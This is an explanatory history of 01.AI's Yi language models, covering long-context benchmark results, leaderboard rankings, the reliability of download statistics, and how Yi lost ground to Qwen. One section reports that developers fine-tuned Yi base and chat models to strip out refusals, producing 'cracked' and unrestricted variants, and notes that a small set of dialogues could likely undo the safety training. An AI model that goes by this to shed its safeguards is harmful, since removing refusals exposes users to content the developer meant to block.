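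Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, set harder tasks at NVIDIA. Some had several hidden items or misleading ones, while others involved following a chain of variables or finding the most common words in a list. Yi-34B's average across 13 tasks declined as the input grew:

| Input length (tokens) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 93.3 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 |

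Hsieh and colleagues counted a context length as effective if the model scored above 85.6, Llama 2 7B's result at 4,000 tokens. By that standard, Yi-34B's effective length was 32,000 tokens, less than a sixth of what 01.AI advertised. The cut-off is arbitrary, and Yi missed it by only 2.4 points at 64,000 tokens. Nearly every model in the study fell short of its advertised length. At 128,000 tokens, Yi ranked fourth of 17, well ahead of Meta's newer and larger Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 66.6.

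Yi's mistakes on long inputs would have mattered to users, though. When the text was all decoy items, its score at 256,000 tokens dropped by about 40 points, and it often returned something close to the right item. Asked for the most common words in a list of 128,000 tokens, it mostly copied the worked example from the start of the prompt. With enough irrelevant paragraphs around the right one, it answered questions little better than it would have without the text. The tasks were artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues had not checked how well the results predict performance on real documents. Still, someone who gave Yi a whole book could expect it to find a distinctive sentence but could not rely on it to combine evidence from many chapters.

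### Who decided what the models would refuse

01.AI had trained only its chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a developer who fine-tuned a base model could leave refusals out of the training data and get a model that rarely refused. In the Chinese version of its video about Dolphin, posted on 15 November 2023, Second State advertised the model as a "cracked" version of Kai-Fu Lee's.

Developers who started from the chat model didn't have to keep 01.AI's limits either. Two Chinese videos from March 2024 promoted versions of Yi-34B-Chat without content restrictions, for adult role-play, and 01.AI included both in its list of tutorials. Since the company had needed so few dialogues to shape the chat model, a developer could probably undo that training with a similarly small set. Quantizing a model involves no new examples, so a quantized chat model should mostly keep the refusals of the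 original.

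## How widely were Yi models used, and what did that show about Chinese open models?

Yi-34B was at or near the top of the main rankings of open models in late 2023, and developers in China and the West built on it. The number of people who used it in those months is much harder to establish. The available counts are much smaller than those for Mistral, Llama and Qwen, so Yi is better evidence that Western developers were willing to build on a Chinese model than that many of them did.

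### Where Yi ranked

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open models by their average score on the same automated tests, mostly multiple-choice questions on knowledge and common sense. 01.AI's project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, puts Yi-34B first among pretrained models in November 2023, ahead of Llama 2 70B and of Falcon-180B, a model five times its size. The same sentence lists Anthropic's Claude, a closed model that could not have been on the leaderboard, among the open-source models that Yi beat, so 01.AI's wording calls for some caution. The leaderboard's lack of a programming test also suited Yi.

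Yi-34B soon lost first place. An undated post on Hugging Face lists Alibaba's Qwen-72B first and Yi-34B second. Two more Chinese models, InternLM2-20B and DeepSeek's 67B model, came next, and the French Mixtral 8x7B was fifth. The post must be from January 2024 or later because it includes InternLM2. Its writer wondered whether training on Chinese text led to better scores.

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 to choose between a chat model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model. Young and colleagues at 01.AI reported that Yi-34B-Chat's score was 94.08 on 21 December 2023, meaning that GPT-4 chose its answer about 94% of the time. 01.AI says the model ranked second to GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in January 2024. But AI judges tend to choose longer answers, so some of that score may come from the essay-like format 01.AI trained its chat models to use.

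Chatbot Arena relies on people instead. A user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where A and B are the two ratings. On the same December day, Yi-34B-Chat had 1110, GPT-3.5 Turbo 1117 and Llama 2 70B 1077. Yi would therefore have won about 49% of votes against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and 55% against Llama. That was a good result for a model that could run on one gaming card, though a much more modest one than second place in the world.

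### What the download counts show

The Hub shows how often people downloaded a model in the past month, but not in earlier months. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, had to start their own daily record in September 2024 for this reason. Old copies of Hub pages fill in a little of Yi's history, beginning nine months after its release:

| Monthly downloads | August 2024 | September 2024 | November 2024 | August 2025 |
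|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 8,280 | 17,500 | – | 15,200 |
| Yi-34B | 4,840 | – | 4,990 | 13,400 |
| Yi-34B-200K | – | 3,690 | – | 13,200 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | – | 5,630 | 8,820 | 48,000 |

In August 2024, Hugging Face counted fewer than 5,000 monthly downloads of the model that had led its leaderboard the previous autumn, and the count was about the same in November. Downloads then rose, and by August 2025 the company's Hugging Face page, *01-ai*, showed more than eight times as many for Yi-34B-Chat as Hugging Face had recorded in September 2024.

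Renewed interest is an unlikely explanation. Yi-34B-Chat went from 342 likes to 356 over those eleven months, and each user can like a model only once. 01.AI had not changed the files of any original Yi model since November 2024. The seven base models listed in August 2025 all had between 10,800 and 15,200 downloads, although they ranged from 6 to 34 billion parameters and included general, long-text and programming models. If people had been choosing models for particular tasks, the downloads would probably have been less even. Software that loads every model on a list, for testing or research, would produce roughly this pattern.

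People also kept downloading Yi-1.5 long after its release. In March 2026, the six standard models in 01.AI's *Yi-1.5 (2024/05)* (2024) collection had about 59,000 monthly downloads combined. Monthly downloads of *Yi 1.5 34B Chat* rose from 10,500 in March to 16,220 by July.

### What a download is

The Hub's download counts can include a lot of automatic traffic. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for particular files, by default a model's small settings file. HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it, also count. A program that checks the settings file every time it starts can therefore add a download each time, even if the weights have been on the computer for months. Hugging Face does not remove repeat downloads by the same user from its ordinary figures.

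Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to correct for this by using Hugging Face's internal records to count each user at most once a day per model. They found that models from before 2023 still had implausibly high counts, because old software kept loading them. For example, vLLM, a widely used program, automatically downloaded a small Meta model from 2022 whenever its developers tested their code. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download in their main rankings only if it came within a year of the model's creation. That rule would exclude all 48,000 downloads of Yi-34B-Chat in August 2025.

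The Hub's download figures don't capture all use of Yi. 01.AI also published the models on the Chinese sites ModelScope and wisemodel, so the Hub's figures probably understate use in China most. A company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. NVIDIA's *yi 34b* (2023) shows that the American chipmaker had Yi-34B in its catalogue by 12 December 2023, less than six weeks after the release, and 01.AI directed users who wanted to chat with the 200K model to Fireworks, an American hosting service. Replicate's *01-ai/yi-34b*, however, records only about 4,000 runs of the base model in roughly two years, or five a day, though most people who wanted a hosted model would have preferred a chat version.

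01.AI's download total also leaves out derivatives uploaded by others, because the Hub credits a download to whoever uploaded the copy. In September 2024, Nous-Capybara-34B, a fine-tune of Yi by Nous Research, had 1,650 monthly downloads, and a long-text version of Dolphin had 732. Longpre and colleagues consider it equally valid to credit the uploader or the maker of the base model, and they used both methods. The choice greatly affects the results. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most downloaded uploader was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for home computers, with 16.4% of downloads, compared with 4.6% for Qwen's own account.

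Counts of a base model's derivatives are an imperfect measure of its influence because they depend on how uploaders label their models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models using tags that name a model's parent. Uploaders don't always add these tags, and someone who fine-tuned chargoddard's converted copy of Yi-34B could truthfully name that copy as the parent instead of 01.AI's original. The total also depends on what counts as a derivative. Of the 18 direct descendants the paper found for IBM's Granite 3.1, only five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. For a model as popular with home users as Yi-34B, leaving out quantized copies could remove most of the derivatives from the count.

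### Yi among the other open models

*The ATOM Report* excludes them, along with derivatives that have five or fewer downloads, and measures each country's and developer's share of new derivatives each month.

| Share of new derivatives | Around Yi's release | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese developers | 10% (November 2023) | 70% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |
| Meta's Llama | 25% (November 2023) | 11% |
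| All European developers | 58% (January 2024) | 4% |

Nearly all of the European share was Mistral's, which peaked at 57% in December 2023. During Yi's best months on the leaderboards, developers were therefore building mainly on a French company's models. Mistral 7B was small enough to fine-tune at home, and Mixtral, which came out that December, was a strong larger model. Four Chinese models led the tests in early 2024, while Chinese models together accounted for a small share of the fine-tuning.

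Yi's share of these figures is unknown. *The ATOM Report* does not include 01.AI in its list of Chinese developers, and the historical download data Hugging Face supplied for it covers only Meta, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. If that list is complete, the 10% figure for November 2023 excludes Yi, and China's real share was somewhat higher.

The omission can only be so large, though. Llama 2's 13B chat model ranked tenth among models of 10 to 50 billion parameters, with 15.5 million downloads by May 2026. To match that, Yi-34B-Chat would have needed an average of more than 500,000 downloads a month since its release, over ten times its count in August 2025. It may have been far more popular in its first winter, but those early downloads would have had to be very large to make up the difference. Longpre and colleagues released weekly download histories going back to 2020, which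 should make it possible to check. 01.AI is not among the ten most downloaded developers they list.

Fine-tuning was even more concentrated than these shares suggest. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. No Yi model is in their table of the 50 most fine-tuned, but 01.AI is also missing from the companies they chart, so its models may not have been in their data. Every language model in the table has 9 billion parameters or fewer. Yi-34B's size made it attractive to owners of a good gaming card, but it was too large for the much larger number of people who fine-tune on less powerful hardware.

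### An early sign or a brief success?

Yi can be read as early proof that Western developers would adopt a Chinese base model. Hartford, Nous Research and the LLaVA group all chose it within three months, when businesses still had to apply to 01.AI for a licence. Its Chinese origin fairly clearly did not put these developers off, and the complaints on its discussion pages were about tensor names and legal terms. NVIDIA's catalogue entry suggests that a large American company had no great reservations either.

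Early adoption of Yi is weaker evidence of influence, because the developers who took it up first tried each new model as it appeared. Once Yi's files matched Llama's format, developers needed little new code to switch to Yi or from Yi to the next model. The LLaVA group moved on from Yi within months.

There is also little sign that Yi made developers more willing to use later Chinese models. Alibaba was already publishing Qwen when Yi came out. If Yi had changed developers' habits, Chinese models should have gained steadily through 2024, but Llama gained the most that year, reaching 44% of new derivatives in August. *The ATOM Report* dates Qwen's real rise from Qwen2.5, in September. It also lists Qwen as the leading base model in June, but attributes most of that month's spike to spam.

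Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models, supports the same conclusion. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most used open models. Among those, Chinese models handled 2.8% of the text around November 2024, a year after Yi's release, and 72.7% by January 2026. The figures would have missed a small number of requests to Yi, but they would have shown a strong Chinese presence in 2024.

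Yi is therefore better described as a brief success in 2023 and 2024, when Mistral and then Llama dominated. Its adoption showed that the market was open to a Chinese developer, and Alibaba later won that market.

### Qwen's rise and 01.AI's retreat

Unlike 01.AI, Alibaba released its models in many sizes, including very small ones, and kept replacing them with newer versions. Eight of the 50 models in Bhandari and colleagues' table are Alibaba's Qwen models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. *The ATOM Report* found that models under 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of all downloads, and that Qwen led that group. Alibaba also released models close to the size that had made Yi-34B useful. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had 34.1 million and 22.2 million downloads by May 2026, though an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, led their size class with 68.3 million.

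By March 2026, Chinese language models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them for Qwen, while American models had 723 million. In February 2026 alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, about 2,600 times as many as the six Yi-1.5 models had in a month that spring. Automatic requests inflate both counts, especially for small models, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Longpre and colleagues find a much smaller lead for China because they count image, speech and other models as well as language models, and put independent uploaders in a separate category. Chinese developers had 6.3% of all downloads since 2020, compared with 27.5% for American developers. For models created from August 2024 to August 2025, however, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. In both studies, China passed the United States after Yi's best period.

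01.AI had stopped competing by then. In January 2025 it transferred most of its pretraining team to Alibaba Cloud, part of the company that makes Qwen. It now adapts other developers' models, much as others once adapted Yi. Yi remains free to use, but a base model quickly loses its appeal if nobody improves it. In August 2025 the latest activity on 01.AI's Hub page was an exchange with a user who wanted a fault fixed in Yi-Coder, its programming model.
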